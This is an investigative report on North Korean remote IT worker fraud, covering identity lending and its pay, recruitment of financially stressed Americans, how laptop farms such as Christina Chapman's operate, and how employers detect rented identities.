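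A team with a stolen identity and a worker who interviews well may not need a lender. Nisos found that the team it followed had three ways of running a job. An American could be the official employee while a North Korean did the work, and the two would split the salary equally. An operative could pose as the employee and do the work, which left the team the most profit. Or an operative could pose as the employee and pass the work to a third party. Only the first requires an American to be the employee, though in the other two the team might still pay an American to host the laptop or take a drug test.

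### What the offers add up to

Recruiters who want a front person don't always mention a salary share. According to Evan Gordenker, an investigator at the security company Palo Alto Networks, a typical pitch comes from a supposed Japanese developer who offers $200 a week to someone who will be the face of his company in the United States. Gordenker thinks some people agree and upload their identity documents within five minutes (Gerut, 2025, *North Korean agents pretending to be IT guys*). Flare's *Code Names, Fake Personas, and Iranian Recruits* describes much higher offers from shell companies, which promise at least $5,000 a month for two or three hours a week of talking to clients, or more than $380 an hour.

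| What the person provides | What it needs | Pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own name, interviews and meetings | Body and login | 20% of salary | Offer to García, Eldritch and García |
| Own name, interviews and meetings | Body and login | 30% of salary | Offer to Raney, Gerut |
| Own name, interviews and meetings | Body and login | 35% of salary | Usual pattern, Eldritch and García |
| Official employee while another person works | Body and login | 50% of salary | Offers by one team, Nisos |
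| Own name and laptop, no interviews | Address and login | 10% of salary | Offer to García, Eldritch and García |
| Verified freelance account | Login, and a face for checks | 20% of earnings | Recruiters' scripts and chats, Heiner |
| LinkedIn profile | Login | $1,000 a month | One lender's pay, Rubrik |
| Home and connection for a laptop | Address | $100 a month | One host's pay, Rubrik |
| Drug test | Body | $300 | Offers by one team, Nisos |
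| Face of a foreign developer's company | Body and login | $200 a week | Typical pitch, Gerut |
| Contact with a shell company's clients | Body | At least $5,000 a month | Recruitment offer, Flare |

Only the LinkedIn lender and Lexi were definitely receiving the sums shown. The other figures are offers or general patterns, and court records of what convicted facilitators earned are a better guide to income. Still, the range makes some sense given how scarce each contribution is. Lexi's $100 a month reflects a connection that was easy to replace. Old LinkedIn profiles are scarcer, and people who can pass a technical interview are the scarcest of the three.

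The person who does the programming may earn less than the person who lends the name. The FBI estimates that the North Korean government takes 85–90% of the revenue. Suppose a job pays $100,000 and the lender keeps 20%. If the state takes its cut from the remaining $80,000, the worker keeps $8,000 to $12,000 and the lender gets $20,000. A defector who uses the name Jin-su said in the BBC's *North Korea sent me abroad to be a secret IT worker* that 85% of his earnings went to the regime.

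### Whom recruiters look for

Recruiters look for people who need money. The FBI found that some teams had discussed the best places online to meet Americans under financial stress, and favoured those who would follow instructions without asking many questions. Gordenker told Fortune that recruiters search forums for recovering gambling addicts, because debt "creates leverage". Nisos found recruiters on Reddit, the chat service Discord and adult webcam sites.

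Heiner found approaches on a website for disabled people and an application to a programme that builds friendships with people who have intellectual disabilities, but he did not consider this a systematic practice. The files also refer to language-exchange sites and advertisements for virtual assistants on job boards in the Philippines. Many of the identity documents belonged to Ukrainian women, which could reflect a preference for women, the war's effects on people's incomes, or where one recruiter happened to be looking.

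According to the FBI, as Greig reported, North Korean workers also ask active-duty members of the US military to host laptops. Separately, the workers look for identities that would let them apply for jobs requiring a security clearance. Service members might be useful for that too, but the FBI mentions them only in connection with hosting.

Recruitment can be slow. Lexi had posted on Reddit that she would do almost anything online for quick cash. Her grandfather was living on disability payments, and she wanted to buy lights for her little sister's bedroom. A recruiter moved the conversation to Discord and spent weeks asking about her day and her hopes of becoming a writer before he mentioned a laptop. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, a Maryland man who later pleaded guilty, met his recruiter through a video game and supplied his driving licence and personal details. North Korean workers used his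 identity to get 13 jobs.

Recruiters need a cover story to explain why a capable programmer cannot work under his own name. The supposed Japanese developer claims to need an American presence, and the GitHub sender claims to have too many interviews to attend. Some recruiters also set up fake companies and produce official-looking documents, according to the FBI. These stories let the recruit think of the arrangement as outsourcing or a favour to a foreigner, which also makes remote access and a salary split seem less odd.

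Jin-su said he first posed as Chinese and offered people in Hungary, Turkey and elsewhere a percentage of his earnings for the use of their identities. He then used those identities to approach people in Western Europe, whose identities he used to apply for American and European jobs. He said people in the UK handed over their identities "so easily" after a little conversation. The BBC could not verify the details, but it read testimony from another defector that supported his claims.

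### How much lenders know

American prosecutors mostly describe facilitators who knew they were deceiving someone. In the indictment announced in October 2026, they accuse two men of helping workers obtain and use fake identity documents, which would be hard to do innocently. Much of the indictment concerns a third American, who allegedly ran a shell company for the scheme and recruited one of the two. Prosecutors did not charge him or explain why not, as Greig noted.

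In an interview with Gerut (2025) for *North Korean operative reveals the inner workings of the IT scam*, a defector and former worker who uses the name Kim Ji-min gave what looks like the opposite account. When she called the Americans involved "accomplices", he objected, saying, "They had no idea we were from North Korea." Gerut took this to mean that the Americans in his experience had been unwitting.

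It's not clear that Kim was talking about lenders. Just before saying the Americans had no idea, he called them "simply clients who placed orders for work", which sounds like the companies that bought his software. When Gerut used the quotation again in October 2025, it followed a sentence about the companies Kim had worked for. Kim got his identities from a different group, the freelance developers who answered his advertisements when he posed as a client. According to the July article, he negotiated with them, dealt with payment and gained access to their accounts, but according to the October one, he stole their identities. Some of them may have been lenders and others victims.

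Even if Kim meant lenders, he and the prosecutors could both be right. A lender can know that someone else will work under her name, and that the employer would object, without knowing that the worker is North Korean. The GitHub message made it clear that employers would be deceived but didn't mention North Korea. A fraud charge depends on whether the accused meant to deceive, and doesn't have to involve the renter's nationality.

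The only available estimate covers North Korea alone. A researcher in Poland who uses the name Black Big Swan told Perlroth that roughly half of the facilitators he had tracked didn't know they were working for North Korea. Rubrik gives no method for this figure. Some of the unaware half must still have known that they were helping to mislead an employer, but others may not have. One military veteran listed "laptop farm" on his résumé, which suggests that he saw nothing to hide. Lexi taped over the laptop's camera because she sensed that something was wrong, but she didn't know whom she was working for.

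Court cases probably overstate how much the average facilitator knows, because prosecutors have reason to choose people whose messages prove they knew. The task is a better guide to what a facilitator knows. Nobody can attend an interview for a job that someone else will do without realising that the employer is being misled, but a person who only keeps a laptop plugged in may believe a story about a foreign company.

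### Who controls the account

The lender can usually take the account back, because she has the face and documents that a new identity check would require. The wages may also reach her first. Under Raney's terms, the salary would have gone to him, and the Bens would have had to trust him to forward 70% to them. Aaron asked for access to García's bank accounts, which would have let him see when the pay arrived and perhaps move it himself.

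Before a job begins, the lender has more leverage than the renter. Aaron told García not to disappear and to stay in touch at all hours. García later invented a rival recruiter, Ralph, who offered a larger share and caused less trouble. Aaron insulted Ralph, suggested he might have caused the login problems, and insisted that García work only with him. The researchers had already told Aaron that he would lose the deal unless he stopped breaking the laptops and started work. Under the combined pressure, he put another member of his team on the job.

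Leaving is harder once the lender has handed over documents. Heiner found that recruiters kept copies of many of these documents, so someone may still open another account in the lender's name after she changes her password. If the renter damages an employer's systems or steals its data while logged in as her, the employer will look for her. She can't easily complain to the platform without admitting that she shared the account.

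When an account is banned, recruiters often suggest that the lender ask a relative or trusted friend to open a replacement. One man in Heiner's files lent his own identity and his brother's for work on a freelance site, and both brothers were photographed holding their documents in what looks like the same room. Some lenders bring in new people with little prompting because they are promised a share of the earnings.

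Neither side can enforce the bargain in court, and the FBI has seen some workers use threats of violence and other intimidation to try to make Americans continue. It advises anyone who fears for their safety to call the emergency number. Workers have also hired people in the United States to appear at laptop hosts' homes and at company offices, according to the parts of the FBI warning that Greig quoted. The FBI did not publish the number of such visits, so the risk to any one host is unknown. The visitors are also paid facilitators and may know no more about their employer than the hosts do.

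## How a laptop farm works

A company that hires a remote programmer usually sends them a laptop that its own staff have set up. The company trusts that laptop more than any other machine and can often tell roughly where it is connecting from. A programmer in China who is posing as a resident of Ohio therefore needs the laptop to stay in the United States, where the host of a laptop farm keeps it switched on and online while the programmer works on it from abroad.

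### From job offer to payday

American employers must confirm that a new employee may work in the country, and many also pay for a background check. Both compare the applicant's details with records. A stolen identity passes because the name, date of birth and Social Security number belong to a real American with an ordinary past, even if the driving licence is forged. Some employers also use E-Verify, a Department of Homeland Security service that compares the details with government records. According to the IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme aimed at denying revenue* (2024), prosecutors accused Christina Chapman and her co-conspirators of causing false information to reach the department more than 100 times. The FBI still recommends E-Verify, along with asking for a US passport or several documents, but only because these measures "can raise friction".

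Staffing agencies can weaken the checks. When Chapman pleaded guilty, the Justice Department noted that her workers often got their jobs through temporary staffing companies or other contractors. The agency may then check the applicant while its client supervises the work, so neither is well placed to notice that the applicant and the worker are different people. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang were the two Americans who managed farms for workers with at least 80 stolen identities. According to the Justice Department's June 2025 announcement, they set up shell companies with websites and bank accounts so that the workers seemed to belong to real American businesses.

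Next, the employer ships the laptop to the American address on the application. The delivery convinces the employer that the worker lives there, although it shows only that somebody accepted the parcel. The Justice Department reported that two hosts, Knoot and Prince, received laptops from companies that believed their new workers lived at the men's homes. A host can also accept parcels for several supposed residents. Prosecutors allege that Juan Cecilio Pena Carrillo hosted laptops at his Texas home under various names and received about $190,000 from five employers (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*). Each company knows only about its own delivery, so it can't tell that other companies' new programmers share the address.

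The host then connects the laptop to the home internet, logs in to the company's network and lets the worker control it remotely. The company's systems record a company laptop, a correct password and an American internet address. All of these are genuine, just as the documents are genuine when someone lends an identity. A worker could disguise his location with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another place, but he still wouldn't have the company's laptop to pass the check on the device.

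Official alerts and court documents describe a few ways to control the laptop from abroad. One is remote desktop software, including the kind that IT departments use to manage machines. Another is a KVM (keyboard, video, mouse) device, which is hardware that lets someone see the screen and operate the keyboard and mouse from elsewhere. According to the FBI, workers have also used a second laptop to control the employer's laptop. These methods can leave traces, but a manager who sees that the worker is online during the day, answers messages and finishes tasks has little reason to ask for a technical inspection.

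Remote control also exposes the employer's data, even if the worker only wants a salary. The FBI says most workers must record their screens so that their own managers can monitor them all day. The recordings end up on the worker's machine, which may be several connections away from the employer's laptop. Some workers also steal data deliberately. In the Wang case, someone overseas used a California defence contractor's laptop to access technical files between January and April 2024, and took information controlled under US arms-export rules.

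Finally, the employer pays the salary. Payroll staff need a name, a Social Security number and an account, and a US direct deposit generally goes to whatever account number the employee supplies. The account may be in the borrowed name or belong to a shell company or the facilitator. Otto reports that prosecutors allege an Ohio man, whom they have not charged, moved more than $320,000 through accounts opened under false names. Chapman had wages paid directly into her own accounts.

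The employer reports the wages to the tax authorities under the identity the worker is using. Because the Social Security number is valid, the income goes onto the record of the number's real owner. According to the indictment in the Chapman case, this created false tax liabilities for more than 35 people. Gerut (2025), in *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million*, reports that one victim was also refused unemployment benefits because a worker was using the victim's Social Security number. Such a refusal can alert a victim to the identity theft, whereas a willing lender would expect the income to appear on their record.

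### Christina Chapman's house

Chapman's case provides the fullest public account of one farm. PC Gamer reported that someone approached her on LinkedIn in March 2020 and asked her to "be the US face" of an overseas company that supplied remote workers. Prosecutors say the conspiracy ran from October 2020 to October 2023, when agents searched her home in Litchfield Park, a Phoenix suburb.

Besides keeping the laptops plugged in, she helped workers verify the stolen identities, installed software on the laptops as they arrived and helped the workers log in, according to the prosecutors' sentencing memo, which Gerut summarises. She stuck a note on each machine with the name of the employer and the matching identity. At one point she had so much to do that she hired two assistants.

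The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) describes how she also received and forged payroll cheques in the stolen names, took wages by direct deposit and transferred the proceeds abroad. She shipped 49 laptops and other devices to China, Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates and Nigeria. Thirty-five of her parcels went to Dandong, the Chinese city on the North Korean border where Kejia Wang also met people involved in his scheme.

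It isn't clear why anyone wanted those laptops abroad. A laptop in Dandong no longer has the Arizona internet connection that made it look American, so the worker would have to disguise its location some other way. Some of Chapman's parcels may have gone to subcontractors. Two of the destinations, Pakistan and Nigeria, are among the countries where the FBI now says North Korean workers usually hire freelancers to do their jobs for them, but the published accounts don't identify the recipients.

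The workers she helped got jobs at 309 US companies, including a major television network, a car maker and an aerospace manufacturer. Two international businesses were also victims. The workers saved job postings from companies they particularly wanted to join. They also tried three times to get jobs at two US government agencies, but generally failed. Prosecutors didn't say why, but it may be because federal jobs often involve fingerprints and stricter vetting.

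The scheme used 68 stolen identities, each at an average of four or five companies. An employer can confirm that an identity is real without learning that three other employers are paying the same person. Court documents refer to "stolen or borrowed" identities, so some of the people may have lent their names, but prosecutors counted all 68 as stolen.

#### What she earned

The salaries came to about $17.1 million. In May 2024 prosecutors had put them at no less than $6.8 million, so investigators apparently traced much more after the charges. Chapman charged the workers $176,850 in fees, about 1% of the salaries. This was around $4,900 a month over three years, before she paid for electricity or her two assistants.

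Chapman earned about as much as an ordinary full-time job pays, while the salaries passing through the scheme averaged $475,000 a month. If all 90 or so of the laptops in her home at the end had been there from the start, she would have earned about $55 a month for each. She probably earned more per laptop than that, because the farm must have taken time to grow. Lexi, the young host in Cincinnati, gets $100 a month for one laptop and does none of the paperwork that Chapman did.

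A 1% share is not typical of American helpers. In the Wang scheme, six facilitators received at least $696,000, roughly 14% of the more than $5 million the workers brought in. They may have had more bargaining power because they set up companies, and Kejia Wang also supervised other hosts and travelled to China to meet his contacts. Chapman lent the workers her home and bank accounts, but not a name that could pass a background check, which recruiters pay more for. Even for just a person's identity and laptop, with no interviews, one offer was 10%.

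The salaries average about $55,000 for each of the 309 companies. If a typical job paid $100,000 a year, each job lasted between six and seven months, and the workers held 57 at a time. This estimate assumes one worker per company, and nobody has published the actual salaries. High turnover would explain why agents found about 90 laptops instead of 309, since many employers had presumably asked for theirs back.

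#### What she knew

Chapman told the FBI she did not know North Korea was involved. She pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money, none of which depends on the workers' nationality.

The evidence that she knew she was deceiving the employers is stronger. She kept notes matching each company's laptop with somebody else's name, and she forged payroll cheques in those names. When she learned of the FBI search, she deleted about ten Skype conversations with the workers, which prosecutors called wilful obstruction. The parcels to Dandong might have made her wonder about North Korea, but Dandong is in China, and North Korean workers often pose as Chinese.

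In July 2025 a federal judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison and three years of supervised release. She also had to forfeit $284,555.92 that she was due to pass on to the North Koreans and pay a judgment of $176,850, the amount she had charged in fees.

The workers lost more than 90 of their employers' laptops in the search of her house, along with the person who received their post and banked their wages.

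### From one large farm to many small ones

The farms that investigators have found since then have been smaller. The IRS reported that Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian man who sold accounts in false names to overseas workers, helped run at least three US farms that held about 79 computers at one point. One of his customers asked him to send a laptop from one of those farms to Chapman's farm. Workers could evidently move a job from one host to another, which makes it easier to spread laptops across many homes.

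| Farm or operation | Date | Sites | Machines | Average per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman's home | October 2023 | 1 | More than 90 laptops | More than 90 |
| Didenko's farms | Before the May 2024 searches | At least 3 | About 79 computers | No more than about 26 |
| Searches in the Wang investigation | October 2024 | 8 | More than 70 laptops and remote-access devices | About 9 |
| Searches in 14 states | 10–17 June 2025 | 21 | About 137 laptops | 6 or 7 |
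| Texas operation | September 2026 | More than 40 | About 187 laptops and KVM devices | Fewer than 5 |

In June 2025 the Justice Department announced that agents had searched 29 sites in 16 states that they knew or suspected to be laptop farms. They had seized about 200 computers, roughly seven per site. Those totals appear to combine eight locations searched in October 2024 in the Wang investigation with another 21 that the FBI searched in June 2025. Together, the two rounds yielded a little over 200 machines. The average per site was lower in the second round, but the first count included some remote-access devices, while the second included only laptops.

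The Texas operation, which the FBI called Operation Lonestar Roundup, involved more homes but slightly fewer machines. Between 21 and 25 September 2026, agents visited more than 40 known or suspected farms. The Justice Department (2026) announced the results on 13 October, along with an indictment in Ohio over a scheme that allegedly placed workers at more than 70 companies. The department did not tell Greig whether the indictment was connected to the Texas raids. Tom's Hardware's *FBI shuts down over 40 North Korean laptop farms*, relaying a New York Times report, adds that the raids had not yet led to any arrests. The authorities had chosen to shut the farms down quickly rather than wait for prosecutors to file charges, and warned that anyone who stayed involved could face criminal penalties.

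The FBI says that workers now spread their laptops over more farms and keep fewer in each one, so that the loss of any single farm does less damage. At the Texas average, it would take about 19 homes to hold the laptops from Chapman's house, and the workers would lose fewer than five in a raid on any one of them. They would lose equally few if a host fell ill, was evicted or quit out of guilt.

Small farms are probably harder to notice too. Several accounts on one internet address are a known warning sign, and platforms have less to find in a house with three laptops than in one with ninety. A courier delivering one computer has no reason to remember the house. A worker with hosts in many states can also have the laptop sent to a place that fits the résumé. A host who looks after two machines can't tell investigators much about the rest of the network.

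#### What it costs the workers

Hosting fees are small compared with the salaries a laptop farm brings in. At Lexi's rate of $100 per laptop, hosting 90 laptops would cost $9,000 a month. That is nearly twice what Chapman charged for all her services, including hosting, but only about 2% of the salaries that passed through her scheme each month.

Finding people is harder. An operation with nineteen hosts has to recruit each one separately, with a cover story and perhaps weeks of conversation. Every host has to learn what to do when a laptop loses its connection, and any of them could quit, keep the laptops or call the FBI. Recruits who don't ask questions are therefore especially valuable.

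Small hosts are also unlikely to do everything that Chapman did, so someone else has to handle the wages, forward parcels and deal with problems. In the Wang scheme this was Kejia Wang, its US manager, who supervised at least five hosts, according to the Justice Department's sentencing release. The Straits Times' *DOJ arrests two, seizes 187 devices in North Korean laptop farm crackdown* (2026) reports a similar allegation about the uncharged Ohio man, who prosecutors say recruited, trained and managed other Americans. Such a network can survive losing one house, but losing its manager could disable many.

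The Texas operation shows another limit to the strategy, since the FBI located more than 40 homes in one state and acted against them within a week. That would have been difficult if nothing connected the homes. The Justice Department said the workers had used a network of fraudulent email accounts, and the security company CrowdStrike had been watching its customers' systems for signs of the workers. The published accounts don't explain how agents got from such evidence to particular addresses. But investigators can still find many small farms together if the farms share workers, accounts or habits.

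CrowdStrike, which assisted the FBI, expects the takedown of a farm to have only a limited effect, mostly in the area where it happened, Otto reports. The company had good reason to present the operation as a triumph, which makes its caution more credible. Adam Meyers, who leads its work against such groups, argued that each seized laptop and exposed helper still raises North Korea's costs. Both views fit a network of small farms, in which workers can replace any single home but have to spend time and money doing it.

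### Why seized laptops are a rough measure

The number of laptops seized in a search can understate how many a host has handled, because the host may have already returned some or sent them abroad. Agents found more than 90 laptops at Chapman's home, but she had shipped 49 devices overseas, and 309 companies had employed her workers. Kejia Wang's hosts kept hundreds of computers over about three years, but the October 2024 searches recovered only about 70 laptops and remote-access devices. Turnover would explain some of the difference, and agents may not have searched every home involved.

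The count doesn't always refer to the same thing either. North Texas e-News' *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network* (2026), which reprints a release from federal prosecutors in Dallas, shows that the 187 items from Texas include KVM devices as well as laptops, so there were fewer than 187 laptops, possibly far fewer if many hosts had one KVM device per machine. Tom's Hardware reports more than 200 devices without explaining the difference. The senior FBI agent in Dallas said that each laptop "potentially represents one company", but 187 would be a poor estimate of the number of companies affected. It is too high for the number of employers on the day of the search if many of the items are KVM devices, and too low for the total number of employers the workers ever had.

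The number of homes searched is also uncertain. The Dallas prosecutors say that the FBI searched more than 40, while the national announcement refers to searches "and other law enforcement action" at more than 40. The second wording could mean that agents only visited or warned some of the hosts. If they searched 30 homes and took all 187 items from those, the average would be a little over six, about the same as in June 2025. Some of the addresses were also only suspected farms, and any without laptops would lower the average without showing how workers distribute their machines.

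Individual farms can also be much larger or smaller than the average. The Ohio man in the 2026 indictment allegedly kept about two dozen laptops online, so medium-sized farms existed well after Chapman's. If one of the Texas homes had held that many, the others would have averaged only about four items each, and some may have had a single laptop, like Lexi's.

The fall from roughly seven machines per farm to fewer than five is weak evidence of a deliberate change by workers. Investigators may have found the biggest farms first, because those received the most parcels and involved the most employers, and the average would then have fallen even if workers had changed nothing. The FBI's statement is better evidence, because the bureau can draw on seized messages and interviews with hosts as well as laptop counts. But it has not published the material behind that statement, and nobody outside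 the investigations can say how many farms are still running.

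## How rented identities are detected

A rented identity combines one person's name and documents with another person's work, and often with a host's address and someone else's bank account. Investigators detect it by finding mismatches between these parts, which may appear in records, the computer's technical traces, the worker's behavior, or the results of a repeat identity check. A cooperative lender can remove some of these mismatches but not others, so a check that exposes a stolen identity may miss a lent one.

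### Records that don't match

An honest applicant's records usually match because they all describe the same person's life. For example, his licence, bank and post tend to point to the same part of the country because he has one home. An impostor assembles papers from different sources, so each may look convincing alone but not when compared with the others.

García worked undercover as a recruit in 2025, and he and Eldritch then posed as an employer. *Smile, You're on Camera. Part 2*, published in August 2026, describes how they invented a cryptocurrency start-up and hired three suspected North Korean developers. A recruiter whom García's character had met on GitHub supplied the first, who called himself Angelo. Angelo recommended Jack, and Jack recommended Lucas. The start-up then asked all three for an identity document, an address and bank details.

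Angelo said he lived in Pasadena, Texas, but sent a California driving licence and the details of a bank account in New York. The image file also contained traces of an AI image tool. Lucas sent a New York licence in somebody else's name. The photograph seemed genuine, and the researchers guess that the licence's real owner took it for an identity check and that it later leaked. Jack's documents were much more convincing. His licence matched the Texas city where he claimed to live, and his Social Security number was valid. The only mismatch was his bank account in Kansas City, which is weak evidence because many honest Texans use a bank in another state.

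The researchers knew whom they were hiring, so the case provides no measure of how long detection takes. But an employer could have caught two of the three hires without special technology by comparing the answers on their first set of forms.

Nisos, an investigations company, spent months in contact with a North Korean job applicant whom it suspected before it offered him anything. Its report *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026) says he applied in June 2025 to be an AI architect, using stolen personal details, a new email account and an AI-written résumé. NBC News' *He was a perfect hire*, which calls him Jo, adds that he claimed to live in Palm Beach Gardens, Florida. When Nisos pretended to engage him for a $5,000 retainer, he gave details of a Missouri bank account. In early August Nisos told the FBI and posted a monitored laptop to a house in Palm Bay. The laptop came back in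 September from a rental home in Melbourne, a third Florida town.

While Jo had the laptop, Nisos could see that five other companies, all in the United States, employed him and his colleagues. Nisos' chief executive, Ryan LaSalle, called their security teams. He told NBC News that most of the companies had no idea about the workers, even those with "pretty robust security teams". Nisos, which studies such workers professionally, had doubts about Jo within one interview, while ordinary employers kept paying his team. How long they had been paying is not public, but that figure would be more useful than anything about Nisos itself.

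Checking records is a weaker defence when a willing lender supplies her own, because they have been consistent with one another for years. Flare's *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* found that workers get into organisations more reliably, and stay longer, when Western collaborators provide the identities, knowingly or not. Some inconsistencies may still appear later, since the FBI has noticed that workers change bank accounts, street addresses and social media accounts unusually often because they keep losing them to bans. A payroll department therefore has some reason to question an employee's third change of bank account in a year.

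### Device and network traces

A laptop farm keeps the employer's computer where the employer expects it to be, but the worker operates it from somewhere else. His commands must be sent to the laptop and its screen image sent back to him.

Amazon caught a systems administrator through a delay in keystrokes. According to heise online's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans*, a staffing agency had filled the job with someone it believed was in Arizona, and Amazon sent a laptop there. Security software on the laptop raised an alarm because keystrokes were taking 110 milliseconds to reach Amazon's servers instead of a few dozen. Amazon watched the worker for a few days and obtained the original job application.

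The size of the delay is consistent with the distance between Arizona and Dandong, roughly 10,000 kilometres. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip would take at least 100 milliseconds, and longer in practice because cables don't run straight. But a delay can't identify a country, let alone a person. A poor home connection can also cause one, as can an honest employee working from a relative's house abroad. The alarm gave Amazon a reason to look more closely, and Amazon based its conclusion on days of monitoring and the job application.

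It isn't clear how long the administrator had been working before the alarm. Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, said the company would not have found the worker if it hadn't been looking for North Koreans (Underhill, 2025, *Amazon Detects North Korean IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues*). Few employers measure typing delays, and even fewer have staff assigned to investigate them.

A customer of the security company LevelBlue hired a remote worker on 15 August 2025 and gave him work involving sensitive Salesforce data, according to Hackread's *North Korean Hacker Lands Remote IT Job, Caught After VPN Slip*. He had passed the standard hiring checks. LevelBlue says software that learns normal patterns of use flagged his logins as suspicious. Threat intelligence (records of addresses and accounts that investigators have linked to earlier cases) then pointed to North Korea. The customer dismissed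 him on 25 August.

In *How We Detected a Suspected North Korean IT Worker*, LevelBlue engineer Luu gives a much shorter time, saying the account was closed within one business day of the first suspicious activity. Both figures can be right, since the longer one is measured from the hiring and the shorter one from the first warning. But they are hard to reconcile with Hackread's statement that the customer's systems were flagging anomalies during onboarding, unless nobody treated those flags as suspicious. The response times that companies advertise may leave out days when an alert went unread.

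Threat intelligence works because workers reuse resources such as servers. The three developers at the fake start-up reached their virtual desktops through three servers, one of which other investigators had already linked to malicious activity. An employer that checked only against known addresses would have missed the other two, which had attracted hardly any notice.

These traces are the most useful evidence of a lent identity when the renter is far away, but they help little when he is nearby. A courier who rents a neighbour's account rides through the same streets as the neighbour would, so his phone's location does not look unusual.

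### Behaviour on the job

Even when an account has valid credentials, a security team can check whether its use fits the person and the role. *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* (Alger, 2026) quotes Michael Centrella, a former assistant director of the US Secret Service, who suggests watching for access to systems outside an employee's role, unexpected working hours and attempts to reach sensitive material. The FBI also suggests watching for software downloads unrelated to the job.

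*How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024) describes an early example at KnowBe4, a company that trains other companies' staff to recognise scams. A software engineer passed four video interviews and a background check under a stolen American identity. His application photograph was a stock picture altered with AI, and the interviewers thought it matched the man on the screen. His new laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived.

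The first alerts came at 9:55 p.m. on 15 July 2024. The security team contacted the engineer, who said he had been following a guide to fix a slow router. They asked him to join a call, but he said he was unavailable and then stopped replying. At about 10:20 p.m. the team cut the laptop off from the network. The company says it lost no data, partly because it gives new staff very limited access.

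Those 25 minutes measure the response to an alert. Sjouwerman doesn't give the date of hiring, and the company had already conducted four interviews, a reference check and a background check without noticing anything. It later found inconsistent names in the background check and concluded that email references had not been enough. The case is also unusual because the worker set off an alarm immediately. Someone who wanted only the salary would have had no reason to install malware on the first day.

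An employer can fire someone for poor work without discovering who they really are. IBTimes UK's *US Company Accidentally Hires North Korean For Remote Work, Gets Blackmailed* relays the security company Secureworks' account of a contractor who downloaded a large amount of sensitive data during a short stay. His employer dismissed him for poor performance and might have suspected nothing more if it had not later received an extortion demand.

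Not all impostors work badly. The developers at the fake start-up searched the web for the basics of their trade and relied heavily on ChatGPT, but a fair number of honest junior programmers do the same. Jo, by contrast, worked up to ten hours a day, six days a week, and held three jobs at once. His day usually began between 1 and 5 a.m. Florida time. Odd hours are a clue, but they are common where employers let people choose their own hours.

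Subcontracting makes behaviour even harder to interpret. Fortune (2025) reported that a US election campaign hired a freelance web developer through Upwork after a phone interview that raised no concerns. The contract ran from 10 May to 27 August 2024, and near the end the developer passed some minor edits to a subcontractor, who was a North Korean worker. Outside researchers were already tracking the worker and knew that he had logged in to the site. The campaign had already interviewed the developer, and with a budget of $2,000 it seems unlikely that it would have paid for further checks.

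### Checking the person again

Interviewers can test whether an applicant's life matches the résumé. Magen Gicinto, who runs human resources at Nisos, asked Jo, an applicant who claimed to live in Florida, how his house had come through "Hurricane George", a storm that never happened. Jo looked off-screen, paused and said that luckily his place was fine. Minutes later she asked him to share his screen, and he left the call. The hurricane question would probably have puzzled a real Floridian, though a nervous applicant might also go along with it rather than correct the interviewer.

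A video that circulated in April 2026 showed a cruder test, in which an interviewer asked a suspected North Korean applicant to insult Kim Jong-un. Park (2026) reported in *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* that the applicant pretended not to understand and ended the call. The test relies on the danger North Koreans face for insulting their leader, so it would not catch a Pakistani subcontractor or an American paid to attend the interview. An honest applicant might also reasonably walk out.

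Checks after hiring can work in the same way, by asking for something the worker can't easily produce. KnowBe4 asked for a phone call. The fake start-up asked for a photo ID from Aaron, the recruiter from the 2025 operation, who had returned as a job applicant. He refused to send it and wanted to wait at least a month, until the company had paid his first salary. Comparing a new employee's face with images from the interview catches an interview stand-in only if someone else appears later.

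Repeating an identity check won't expose a rented identity if the lender cooperates. North Korean workers already pay Americans to attend meetings on camera and give fingerprints. If an employer asks for a second video call, or even an office visit, the lender will appear. This confirms that the lender exists and is still willing to turn up, but not that the lender does the work.

#### Face checks for couriers and drivers

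Delivery and ride-hailing platforms repeat identity checks far more often than most employers do. The app prompts whoever is logged in to take a new selfie, typically before a shift or at intervals, and software compares it with the photo on file. If the faces don't match, the platform can block the account while it investigates.

A selfie check works against a renter who has only a password. Someone using a stolen identity can't ask the victim for a selfie, and someone who bought an account outright may have lost touch with the seller. But a lender who is nearby, or who is paid every week to stay available, can take the selfie, and the renter then works for the next ten hours. The platform wants to know who is at the customer's door, but the check only establishes that the lender was in front of a camera for a few seconds.

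More frequent checks would make lending less convenient, especially for brokers who manage many accounts and lenders who live in another town. They would be less trouble for a courier who lives with the cousin whose account he uses. The trade would probably shrink, and friends and relatives would make up a larger share of it. Nobody has published figures that show whether this has happened.

Customers are better placed than the software to spot a rented account, because they can compare the courier with the photograph in the app at delivery, as the CBS reporters in Los Angeles did. But they have little reason to look, especially if the courier has left the food on the doorstep. An honest courier with a new haircut or an old photograph could also lose a day's work if a customer reports them.

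### The FBI's "identity in depth"

Since every signal has an innocent explanation, the FBI advises companies to combine them. It calls this "identity in depth", after the computer security practice of layering defences. Companies should also limit what each account can reach and keep verifying identity throughout employment. One weak signal is not enough to draw a conclusion, but several together can justify a closer look.

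The signals also reach different departments. Human resources sees the address on the application, payroll sees a change of bank account, IT sees remote-control software, and the manager knows that the new programmer never turns on a camera. Each signal is ordinary on its own, so nobody raises it until the departments talk to one another. The FBI therefore recommends that they work together.

It also warns that aggressive controls carry "unusually high risks of generating false positives". Honest remote workers travel, move house, work at night and use much of the same software as dishonest ones. Lists of banned names are particularly unfair, because a name that a North Korean worker has used often belongs to a victim of identity theft, whom employers could then refuse to interview.

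Even a good test produces many false alarms when impostors are rare. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants for remote jobs, suppose one is an impostor. A test that catches 90% of impostors and wrongly flags 2% of honest applicants will probably flag the impostor, but it will also flag about 20 honest people (2% of 999). A company that rejects everyone flagged would turn away about 20 honest applicants to stop at most one impostor.

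If the company gives those 21 people a second test that is just as accurate but measures something unrelated, an average of 0.8 impostors and 0.4 honest people will fail both. About two in three people who fail both tests are impostors, compared with about one in 23 of those who fail the first. However, requiring people to fail both tests reduces the share of impostors caught from 90% to 81%.

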